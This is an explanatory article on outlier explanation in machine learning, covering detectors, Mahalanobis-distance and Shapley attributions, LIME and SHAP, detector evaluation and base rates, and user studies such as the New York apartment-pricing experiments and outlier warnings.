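# Outlier explanation: flagging unusual inputs to a machine-learning model and telling users why they are unusual

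## Unusual inputs, detectors and explanations

Outlier explanation means telling people what is unusual about an input to a machine-learning model when that input differs from the data the model was trained on. It combines outlier detection with explainable AI. Statisticians have searched data for odd observations for many decades, sometimes to remove errors and sometimes because the odd cases were the interesting ones. Explainable AI is a much younger field that develops ways to show people how a model reached its output. Both are useful here because a trained model returns an answer for any input in the right format. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that was trained only on cats and dogs and then receives a photograph of an airplane. It can only answer "cat" or "dog", and if the airplane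 happens to share the features that separate the two animals, it may answer with high confidence and give the user no sign that anything is wrong.

An outlier is an input that differs markedly from most of the data a model or detector was built on, and an inlier is one that resembles those data. *A survey on outlier explanations* (Panjei, Gruenwald and colleagues, 2022) starts from a much-repeated definition by Hawkins, which adds that an outlier lies so far from the other observations that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. An out-of-distribution input is one that actually comes from a different source or population than the training data. An input can be both, or only one of the two. Suppose a model learned from the body measurements of adults in one city. A local basketball player 2.10 metres tall is an outlier but belongs to the same population as the training data. A visitor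 of average height from another continent is an out-of-distribution input, and no method that uses height alone could pick her out. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) separate near from far out-of-distribution inputs. For a model trained on cats and dogs, an unfamiliar breed of dog would be near and hard to detect, while a house would be far and easy to detect.

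The detector is the method that decides whether an input is unusual, and it is often separate from the model that makes the prediction. It gives each input an outlier score, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and the system flags the input if the score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more outliers but also produces more false alarms. Detectors for neural networks usually compute the score from the network's internal features or its confidence, while simpler detectors use the input values directly.

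An outlier explanation describes why the detector treated an input as unusual. It differs from an explanation of the prediction, such as "The model refused this loan because the income is low." An outlier explanation for the same loan would be "Hardly anyone in the training data had an income this low," which gives the applicant or the bank clerk a reason to doubt the refusal.

### Unusual, wrong or unsuitable

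A prediction can be correct even when its input is flagged as unusual, though users may assume otherwise. The detector compares the input with the training data and does not check the prediction against the truth. Whether the model is suitable for that input, whatever its prediction, is a separate question.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a model can be right about unusual inputs and wrong about ordinary ones. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and tested it on increasingly brightened pictures. The network classified 93.7% of the original test pictures correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, where the pictures already look washed out, and 37.9% at a factor of four. Most of the mildly brightened pictures were therefore unusual inputs with correct predictions. The network also misclassified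 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had trained on, although no input is more ordinary than a training example.

The same researchers then tested how much a perfect outlier detector would help. They simulated one using the known labels for which pictures were outliers, and ran it on 27 outlier sets with two network designs each. When the outliers showed classes the network had never learned, every answer on them was bound to be wrong. The perfect detector caught all of those errors, but in most runs it still missed more than 7% of the network's total errors, because these were on ordinary pictures. When the outliers were altered versions of familiar pictures, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches rather than the outliers it detects. This seems right for a component that silently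 blocks bad outputs, but the case is less clear for a message to a user, because nobody knows at the moment of use whether the prediction is wrong, whereas the message can describe how the input is unusual.

Suitability is the hardest of these notions to define. The cat–dog classifier has no right answer for the airplane. A model can also become unsuitable while its inputs stay ordinary. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a cough and a runny nose meant something different during the COVID-19 pandemic than before it, so a diagnostic model from 2018 would have met familiar symptoms in 2020 and drawn outdated conclusions. A model can also be right by luck, a problem that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) addresses in software that guides an aircraft by camera. One check tests whether the picture is plausible for the environment the system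 should operate in, and another tests whether the output looks statistically atypical. The paper adds a check on whether the network's internal representation contains the features its final stage relies on. If they are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even when the picture looks valid and the output is confident. The paper calls this "out of model scope", but Guérin and colleagues use the same term for any wrong prediction, so readers need to check how each author defines it.

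### One flag, three explanations

An example with invented numbers shows what an outlier explanation can contain. It uses adults' height and shoe size, standardised so that each value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, so tall people mostly have large feet. One person is tall with small feet, with values (1.5, −1.5), and another is tall with large feet, with values (1.5, 1.5). No single value is remarkable, because about one adult in fifteen is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average in height, and as many are that far below average in shoe size.

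A standard outlier score for such data is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average while taking the correlation into account. For two standardised features a and b with correlation r, its square is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

For the tall person with large feet, this gives (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. For the tall person with small feet, the middle term changes sign and the result is 8.1 / 0.36 = 22.5, although the two people are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. If the data follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, only 1% of people have a D² above 9.21. With that threshold, the detector flags the person with small feet but not the one with large feet.

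One way to explain why an input was flagged is a feature attribution, which divides the score among the features. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly among players. An average person has a D² of 0. Replacing the average height with the flagged person's real height raises D² to 6.25, and then replacing the average shoe size with the real one raises it by a further 16.25, to 22.5. In the opposite order, shoe size adds 6.25 and height adds 16.25. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which here is (6.25 + 16.25) / 2 = 11.25 for both height and shoe size.

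The sum is right and the division is fair, but a user who reads "height 11.25, shoe size 11.25" will probably conclude that both measurements are extreme. A giant who stands 4.5 standard deviations above average in both height and shoe size also has a D² of 22.5 and gets 11.25 for each feature. He therefore gets the same explanation as the tall person with small feet, though the two are unusual in different ways. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser propose a finer division that gives pairs of features their own share. For the tall person with small feet, it assigns 20 of the 22.5 to the combination and 1.25 to each feature alone. For the giant, the combination's share is negative because large feet make great height less surprising.

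Another answer compares a value with its conditional expectation, the value predicted from the other features. For a height of 1.5, the expected shoe size is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the shoe sizes of people of that height have a standard deviation of 0.6. The actual value of −1.5 is 2.7 below the expected value, or 4.5 standard deviations. The explanation is then that the feet are far smaller than expected for someone this tall, which correctly places the oddness in the relation between the two measurements.

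It also depends on an unstated choice, since one could equally start from the shoe size and find the height 4.5 standard deviations too great. *Detecting Deviating Data Cells* (Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche, 2016) concludes that with only two features, one cannot identify which value is the odd one. More features can resolve this. If hand length and arm length also fit a tall person, the shoe size is the odd value. The paper's method predicts every value in a table from the features that correlate with it and flags values that are too far from the prediction. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) reports that, in data on 297 cars from a television programme, the method flags the width of the Fiat 500 Abarth, which is unremarkable among cars in general but small for a car with that top speed and acceleration. The method also flags a Peugeot 107's listed weight of 210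 kilograms, which is a typing error, and the BMW i3's extreme fuel economy, which is real because the i3 is an electric car with a small auxiliary engine. Telling the error from the real value requires knowledge of cars and cannot be done by calculation on the table alone.

The remaining answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the result. If the shoe size had been 0.38 standard deviations below average instead of 1.5, with the same height, D² would have been just under 9.21 and the detector would not have flagged the input. This is easy to check by changing the value and running the detector again. But other changes also clear the flag, such as lowering the height to 0.38 standard deviations above average, or moving both values to about 0.95 standard deviations from average. These counterfactuals concern only the flag, and clearing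 it does not necessarily make the model's prediction any better.

The choice of comparison matters more when there are more features. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser work through a case with five features, all strongly correlated (0.9), and the values 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5. Features this strongly correlated should have nearly equal values, but these increase from first to last. When the values are compared with the overall average, which is zero for every feature, the Shapley values identify the last three features as unusual. An algorithm that moves the most unusual values towards the average until the input is no longer flagged, in effect a search for a counterfactual, changes the same three. When the values are compared instead with a reference point that takes the other features into account, the explanation identifies the first two. Both explanations follow correctly from their reference points,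 but a user who sees only one can't tell that the other exists.

### LIME and SHAP

Few detectors are as transparent as a Mahalanobis distance. To explain the others, people mostly use two general-purpose feature-attribution methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input (for text, by deleting words at random) and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the few largest weights as the explanation. Because the copies are random, the explanation is itself uncertain, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) discusses at length.

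*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which extends the Shapley calculation to any model. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, measures how the expected output changes, and averages these changes over all orders. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way to divide the output additively among the features meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical versions often fill in the hidden features as if they were independent of the known ones. For a tall person whose shoe size is hidden, this means averaging over every shoe size, including sizes that tall people rarely have.

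Both methods were made to explain predictions, but they can also explain a flag when applied to the detector, with the outlier score in place of the prediction. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) describes this use. It matters whether a user is looking at a SHAP chart for the model or for the detector, because the charts look alike but the first explains a prediction and the second explains an outlier score.

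### How good is a detector?

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of outliers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of inliers it flags. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inlier. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing, and scored the pictures by how uncertain the network was. The AUROC was 0.97, but some shirts and shoes still got lower scores than some badly written digits.

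The AUROC also depends on which inputs the detector is supposed to flag. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the same formula for two labels, "is an outlier" and "is misclassified". A detector can do well on one and poorly on the other, for the reasons Guérin and colleagues found.

Someone who has to act on the flags needs a more concrete measure, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. This is the share of outliers caught when the threshold is set to keep false alarms at a tolerable level. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with scores based on the classifier's confidence, and set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary pictures passed. On average, more than 60% of the outliers also passed, so the detection rate was below 40% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

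Even an excellent detection rate can go with mostly false flags, because outliers are usually rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, and that a detector catches 95% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inliers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flags, 95 (about 16%) are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of outliers among the inputs, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the flags in this example to be correct.

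The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it stays the same however rare the outliers are (*OOD-RL-Bench*, 2026). Test sets with many outliers can also make a detector look better. The experiments in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one outlier for every five ordinary inputs, and with that mixture 79% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. The rarity of outliers can even reverse a ranking. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compares a combination of several detectors with a single one. When 1% of images are synthetic, 13% of the combination's alerts are correct, against 57% of the single detector's, because the combination raises false alarms more than nine times as often. For surveillance video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a median of about 32,000 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames, at thresholds that catch 90%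 of the abnormal frames. A guard would see fewer alarms if consecutive frames were merged into one, but still too many.

In the example, five in six flags are false alarms, so most of the outlier explanations that people read will be about ordinary inputs. Explanations therefore often need to help people dismiss a flag quickly and correctly.

### Tests for an explanation

Whether an explanation is any good can mean several things, and a success on one count guarantees nothing on the others.

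An explanation is faithful if it describes what the detector or model actually used. Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen describe an unfaithful explanation. A bank's card-fraud detector flags unusually large payments and payments from new places, but the explanation method attributes a flag to the payment being made at midnight. A customer would find that plausible, but it has nothing to do with how the detector works. One can test faithfulness without asking people, by changing the features named in the explanation and checking whether the score changes. Such a test shows only that the explanation matches the detector. If the detector uses the wrong features, a faithful explanation will describe them accurately, and exposing such errors may be its most useful function. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from ordinary prediction. A classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity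 with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. The inputs were ordinary and most answers were right, but the model was unsuitable for any text without those headers.

Comprehension is how well the reader understands the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of contributing features, however exact it is. Panjei and colleagues, drawing on research about everyday explanation, say that people tend to want a contrast with the normal case and one or two causes picked from many. Shortening an explanation this way can make it less faithful, because the detector may have used the features that were left out. An explanation can also be exact and short but still misleading, like the two values of 11.25 in the worked example. The way to find this out is to ask people what they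 took the explanation to mean.

Whether explanations lead to better decisions is the strictest test, and the one that matters most to whoever pays for the system. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people without expertise could use LIME explanations to pick the better of two classifiers, but choosing a model is a different task from judging a single prediction. To test whether explanations help people judge single predictions, an experiment has to compare people with and without the explanation, both on cases where the model is right and on cases where it is wrong. Otherwise a message that merely makes people suspicious will look like a success. Suppose the model is still right on 80% of the 95 outliers caught in the table, as the picture classifier was on mildly brightened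 images. A user who overrides all 95 predictions then rejects 19 wrong answers and 76 correct ones.

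## Apartment prices: a message that points out the unusual features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They used unusual inputs to make the model fail, and in the fourth experiment they added a message pointing out what was unusual.

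The task was to guess what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Participants were people in the United States who did the task for a few dollars on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each apartment they saw eight features, including the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the maintenance fee. Most of them also saw a prediction from a linear model. In its simpler form, the model used only two features:

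price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

An eight-feature version kept these numbers and added terms for the other six features. Both versions explained 82% of the variance in sale prices, so their predictions were a decent guide to the prices of most apartments.

The formula overestimates the price of an apartment that has more bathrooms than its size and bedrooms would suggest. Extra bathrooms mostly come with bigger apartments, so the $350,000 the formula adds for each bathroom probably reflects more than the bathroom itself. For a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with one bathroom, the formula gives $816,000. With three bathrooms it gives $1,516,000, although the extra bathrooms take up part of the same 726 square feet. The researchers invented this three-bathroom apartment because their data contained no suitable real one. They also used a real one-bedroom,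 two-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, which sold for $649,000. The two-feature formula gives $1,190,000 for it.

Like the tall person with small feet, the apartment is unusual largely because of its combination of values. But three bathrooms were also new to the participants, since none of the ordinary apartments they saw had more than two.

### A visible formula made the error harder to correct

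Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups used a model and the fifth had none. The model had either two or eight features, and it was either visible, with its numbers on the screen, or hidden. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then priced twelve more without feedback. The two unusual apartments always came last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. For each of the twelve, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, and then gave their own price.

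People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The average pricing error was $232,000 to $248,000 in the groups with a model and $331,000 without one. People with a model would have priced apartments more accurately if they had copied its predictions.

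For the three-bathroom apartment, people with a visible formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a hidden one (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected the visible formula to help people catch the error. Average answers in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups' distances from the prediction did not differ significantly, but this apartment had a real sale price, so the researchers could measure people's errors. People with a model made larger errors than people without one, and a visible formula led to larger errors than a hidden one.

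Experiment 2 repeated this with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The result for the three-bathroom apartment was the same (p < 0.001).

In Experiment 3, the 1,000 participants instead priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, then saw the predictions and revised their answers. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards a prediction as a share of the distance to it. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The group averages were between 0.55 and 0.64, and did not depend on whether the advice came from a "model" or a "human expert". This time, people with a visible formula were no worse at correcting either unusual apartment (p = 0.337 for two bathrooms and p = 0.847 for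 three).

A null result like this could mean that everyone caught the errors or that everyone missed them equally. The 2018 text gives the more hopeful interpretation, that people who could see the formulas corrected the errors better than in the earlier experiments. This compares separate experiments that used different procedures, and the version published in 2021 omits the claim.

### Information overload and anchoring

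The researchers offer two reasons why a visible formula might hurt in Experiments 1 and 2 but not in Experiment 3. One is information overload, where a screen full of coefficients and multiplications distracts people from the apartment itself, so they fail to notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In Experiment 3, participants had already looked at every apartment without a formula.

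The other is anchoring, the tendency of a number in view to pull later estimates towards it. In Experiments 1 and 2, people gave their final price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-feature formula could guess the prediction well, so when the model overpriced an apartment, the number on their screen was much too high. People with a hidden model had a better anchor because they guessed lower, apparently on the mistaken assumption that the model would allow for the odd layout. In Experiment 3, the number on the screen was instead the person's own first estimate of the price.

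The prediction itself is also an anchor. The researchers suspect this is why everyone with a model in Experiment 1 priced the unusual apartments higher than people without one. Experts are susceptible to anchoring too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found an average weight of advice of 0.51, and people gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

### Experiment 4: the red message

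The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, which also removed the anchor that had differed between the groups. All 800 participants were new and used the two-feature model. Half saw the formula and, independently, half saw a message on the unusual apartments, which made four groups of about 200.

After five practice apartments, everyone priced five ordinary apartments, then two unusual ones with an ordinary one-bedroom apartment between them. One unusual apartment was the 726-square-foot one from before. The other also had one bedroom and three bathrooms but only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,140,000. For each apartment, people saw the prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own price.

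The message was in red. Above the 726-square-foot apartment it read "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." Below the apartment's details, people were also asked to "take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration when making predictions".

The published version gives the average answers in dollars:

| | 726 sq ft | 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
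| Model's prediction | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |
| Visible formula, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden formula, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible formula, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden formula, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

The researchers compared the groups with t-tests. A t value gives the difference between two averages in standard errors, and for groups this large, a value beyond about 2 in either direction is statistically significant. People who saw the message went further below the model's prediction than those who didn't, with t(791) = −4.72 for the 726-square-foot apartment and t(795) = −5.00 for the 350-square-foot one (p < 0.001 for both). Without the message, a visible formula again kept people closer to the bad prediction, with t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51 (p < 0.001 for both). With the message,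 the difference between visible and hidden formulas was not significant. It was almost zero for the 726-square-foot apartment (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996) and $50,000 for the 350-square-foot one (t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101).

Averaged over visible and hidden formulas, the message lowered people's prices by a little over $100,000 for each apartment. That is 7% of the model's prediction for the larger apartment and 10% for the smaller, or about a third of a standard deviation of people's answers. The effect is real but not large. Nobody knows the right prices, because neither apartment exists. But the real one-bedroom apartments in the experiments sold for between $525,000 and $1.17 million, and even with the message, people on average valued the 726-square-foot one-bedroom apartment at more than the most expensive of these. A third bathroom may add some value, but the message probably corrected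 only part of the error.

The evidence that the message cancelled the harm done by the visible formula is also stronger for one apartment than for the other. The researchers tested the gap between visible and hidden formulas separately with and without the message. Finding a significant gap in one case but not in the other does not show that the two gaps differ, which would take a direct comparison. A rough calculation from the published averages and t values gives a change in the gap of about 2.6 standard errors for the 726-square-foot apartment, which is convincing, but only about 1.4 for the 350-square-foot one, which could easily be chance.

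Experiment 4 strengthens the case for information overload. The visible formula still did harm after the researchers removed the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation. But the experiment did not measure attention. People may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the price anyway, because a formula that valued each bathroom at $350,000 seemed to justify it. Participants' stated confidence doesn't settle this. People with the visible two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model in Experiment 1, but not in Experiment 2. The message also lowered prices by $50,000 and $80,000 among people with a hidden formula. Overload from the formula can't explain that part of the effect, because these people saw no coefficients.

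### Was it the reason that helped?

The message combined an alert ("Attention", in red), a reason (the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms) and an instruction to take the layout into account. Participants saw either the whole message or none of it, so the experiment shows that the message changed people's answers but not whether the reason contributed.

Each part of the message could plausibly have worked alone. The alert might have made people look again, and three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment are easy to spot. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) provides other evidence that a warning can work without a reason tied to the case. The instruction might have worked by hinting that the researchers expected a different answer, and people doing paid work tend to go along with such hints. The reason did not mention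 the model or indicate whether the predicted price was too high or too low, so participants had to work out for themselves that the bathrooms had inflated it.

To separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the warning, an experiment would need at least one group that sees only "This apartment is unusual" and another that also sees why. A third group, given an irrelevant reason such as the distance to the subway, would show whether people use the content of the reason or are merely reassured by getting one. Without such groups, the result supports outlier messages in general more than outlier explanations in particular.

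The message also appeared only on the two unusual apartments. The model's price was far too high for both, so even general distrust of the model would have counted as a success. Showing a message on the ordinary apartment between them would have been a good test for such distrust. The model priced that apartment at $878,000, but it sold for $1.17 million, so a message that led people to lower the price would have made their answers worse. The experiment included no false alarms. Where outliers are rare and most flags are false alarms, people may soon stop reading them.

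The researchers wrote the message themselves, without a detector. They knew the model's formula and had used its large bathroom coefficient to design apartments that it would overprice, so they knew which features to mention. They could leave out everything else that was odd, such as the floor area of the 350-square-foot apartment, the smallest in the experiment. A real detector would have to find the unusual apartments and then choose what to mention. To name the combination in the message, it would also need the wider set of features that the participants had, because the two-feature model doesn't use the number of bedrooms. With only the model's inputs, it could at best have reported too many bathrooms for the floor area.

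Psychologists call a situation like this the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction for that person. Similarly, participants knew about the bedrooms, which the two-feature model did not take into account. An outlier explanation may be most useful when it draws attention to a fact that the user can see but that is not among the model's inputs.

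### The researchers' proposals, and later work

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that systems should alert users to possible outliers, which an auxiliary model could learn to detect. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks for them. They present these as ideas to test. The suggestion to ask for an estimate first is based on Experiment 3, where the harm from visible formulas disappeared, but that experiment changed several things at once.

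The researchers acknowledge that their experiments were narrow. The participants were laypeople, the models were linear, and the only task was pricing property, so a doctor using a neural network might behave differently. The sessions were short, so they do not show how people would treat such a message after seeing it every day for months. The researchers also did not record how participants reasoned. Someone who lowered a price may have understood why the model was wrong, or may just have felt that the number was too high.

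The finding that a visible formula does harm is fairly secure for this task, because the team found it in Experiment 1, replicated it in Experiment 2, and found it again in Experiment 4 with a different procedure. The evidence for the message's effect comes only from Experiment 4, which no independent team appears to have repeated, although the team has published the data and code for checking the analysis. Later researchers have used the same materials or similar tasks for other purposes. *(De)Noise* (2024) used the New York apartment data to study how to reduce inconsistency between people's estimates. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) had people price houses with a linear model that lacked three of the eight features they could see, which is another broken-leg problem.

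Results on whether visible models help people are still mixed. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared visible and hidden models among 280 people and found slightly smaller errors with the visible one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, sets the apartment result beside studies in which explanations did help people find problems in models or data. Both kinds of result can be true, since the researchers, who had time to study the formula, could see from it exactly which apartments the model would overprice, even though the same formula distracted participants from an odd apartment.

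## Warnings that an input lies outside the training data

The researchers wrote the red message about apartments by hand and showed it only where the model was badly wrong. In everyday use, ordinary and unusual inputs are mixed together, and a rule has to decide which ones get a warning. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (accepted at *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* by July 2025), reports three experiments on this situation. The experiments tested whether people correct an algorithm's predictions more on outliers than on inliers, as they should, and whether a notice about the input helps.

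### Naive adjusting

The paper uses a bias-adjustment framework, in which a person tries to correct the algorithm's bias, meaning its systematic error on a given kind of input. The algorithm is mostly close on inliers, so a small correction is enough. On outliers it extrapolates, extending a pattern beyond the data in which it appeared, so the correction should be larger. The researchers expected people to make corrections that are too similar on both, which they call naive adjusting.

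Suppose an algorithm predicts how long a courier's trip will take and has learned only from trips of up to 10 kilometres. Its predictions for these ordinary trips are 2 minutes too short on average. Beyond 10 kilometres the shortfall grows by a minute per kilometre, so a 20-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes longer than predicted. The ideal correction is therefore +2 minutes for an ordinary trip and +12 for a 20-kilometre one. A naive adjuster who has noticed that the predictions are too short adds 7 minutes to all of them, which is 5 minutes too much for ordinary trips and 5 too little for 20-kilometre ones. If the two kinds of trip are equally common, any single correction between 2 and 12 minutes differs from the ideal by 5 minutes on average.

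In the first experiment, which ran online, some participants saw only inliers, some only outliers, and some a mix. *Warnings and Endorsements* measures the absolute deviation of each person's answer from the optimal prediction. This deviation was 143% to 176% larger with the mix than with inputs of one kind. Since people who saw only outliers did much better than people who saw the mix, outliers can't have been too hard to correct for in themselves. People failed to change their correction from one input to the next.

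Comparing people's predictions with the optimal prediction instead of the real outcome leaves out luck, so effects look larger than they would in a company's records. If real trip times vary around the best possible prediction with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a person whose predictions are always 5 minutes away from the best one has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 11.2 minutes against real trip times. Halving the 5 minutes lowers that error only to about 10.3 minutes.

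### Warnings and endorsements

In the second experiment, some participants saw a warning when an input's feature values made it an outlier. Others saw an endorsement, a notice that the values made it an inlier. Warnings reduced the deviation from the optimal prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

These effects are large for such a simple notice, but they probably don't remove all the extra deviation caused by mixing kinds of input. The deviation would have to fall by 59% to 64% to match that of people who saw only one kind of input in the first experiment. This comparison is rough because it spans two experiments.

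Surprisingly, the combination did better than the warning alone. If people know that every outlier gets a warning, they can infer that an input without one is an inlier, so the endorsement adds no information. The extra gain suggests that people don't make this inference or don't act on it. In the courier example, a person who sees only warnings might learn to add 12 minutes to the long trips but keep adding 7 to the ordinary ones.

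When a detector misses an outlier, a system that endorses unflagged inputs wrongly assures the user that the input is ordinary, whereas a system that only warns shows no message. The detector from the earlier table flagged 590 of 10,000 inputs, so a system using it would endorse the other 9,410, including five outliers. A simple detector could miss many more. For example, one that only checks whether each value lies within the range of the training data would miss the tall person with small feet, because neither measurement is extreme. Users may well also stop reading endorsements if they appear on 94% of inputs.

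### Just outside the range

A warning is binary, but an input can be unusual to any degree. The third experiment therefore added "fringeliers", inputs with feature values only marginally outside the range of the training data, such as a courier trip of 10.5 kilometres. The algorithm is hardly any worse at that distance than at 10 kilometres, and the ideal correction is 2.5 minutes. Someone who has learned to add 12 minutes at every warning would be 9.5 minutes off, compared with 4.5 for the naive adjuster who adds 7. Warnings could therefore make people's corrections worse near the boundary. The researchers report that both warnings and endorsements remained effective when fringeliers were present. This is reassuring for systems that use a sharp cut-off, since some inputs will fall just beyond it.

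Fringeliers are also the closest these experiments come to false alarms. An actual false alarm is worse, because the flagged input needs no more correction than any other. If the courier's system flags an ordinary trip by mistake and the person adds 12 minutes, the deviation rises from 5 minutes to 10. A correct flag on a 20-kilometre trip lowers it from 5 to 0. The loss from a false alarm equals the gain from a correct flag, whatever the person's habitual correction between 2 and 12 minutes. So for people who trust every warning, warnings improve the answers on flagged trips only if more than half of the flags are correct. In the earlier table, 16% were. No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to deliberately false outlier warnings.

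### What people do without a flag

Without a warning, people may not trust a model less when an input is unusual. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution inputs, although it performed worse on them, which Lai and colleagues call surprising.

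Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found more mixed results in three tasks with 1,296 paid online participants each. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained the pretrial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, with no labels to tell them apart.

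The accuracy of people who had no help and of the model on its own, in percent, was as follows:

| | Familiar: people | Familiar: model | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Guessing gives 50% in the first two tasks. The models' accuracy fell partly because the researchers picked the age and length limits, and even the random sample of cases, to make the drop large. The table therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a typical model loses on unfamiliar inputs. It also shows that the unfamiliar cases differed in difficulty from the familiar ones. People had never trained on older defendants, but they also did worse on the young ones, who may be harder to predict. Short biographies were easier for people than long ones.

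On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in every task and with every kind of help (p < 0.001). On unfamiliar cases, they still did worse in the profession task but roughly matched the AI in the two tasks about defendants, where the few small advantages were not significant. The gap between people and the AI was smaller on unfamiliar cases in nearly every group. It also shrank for people who never saw the AI's predictions, so much of the change came from the AI getting worse.

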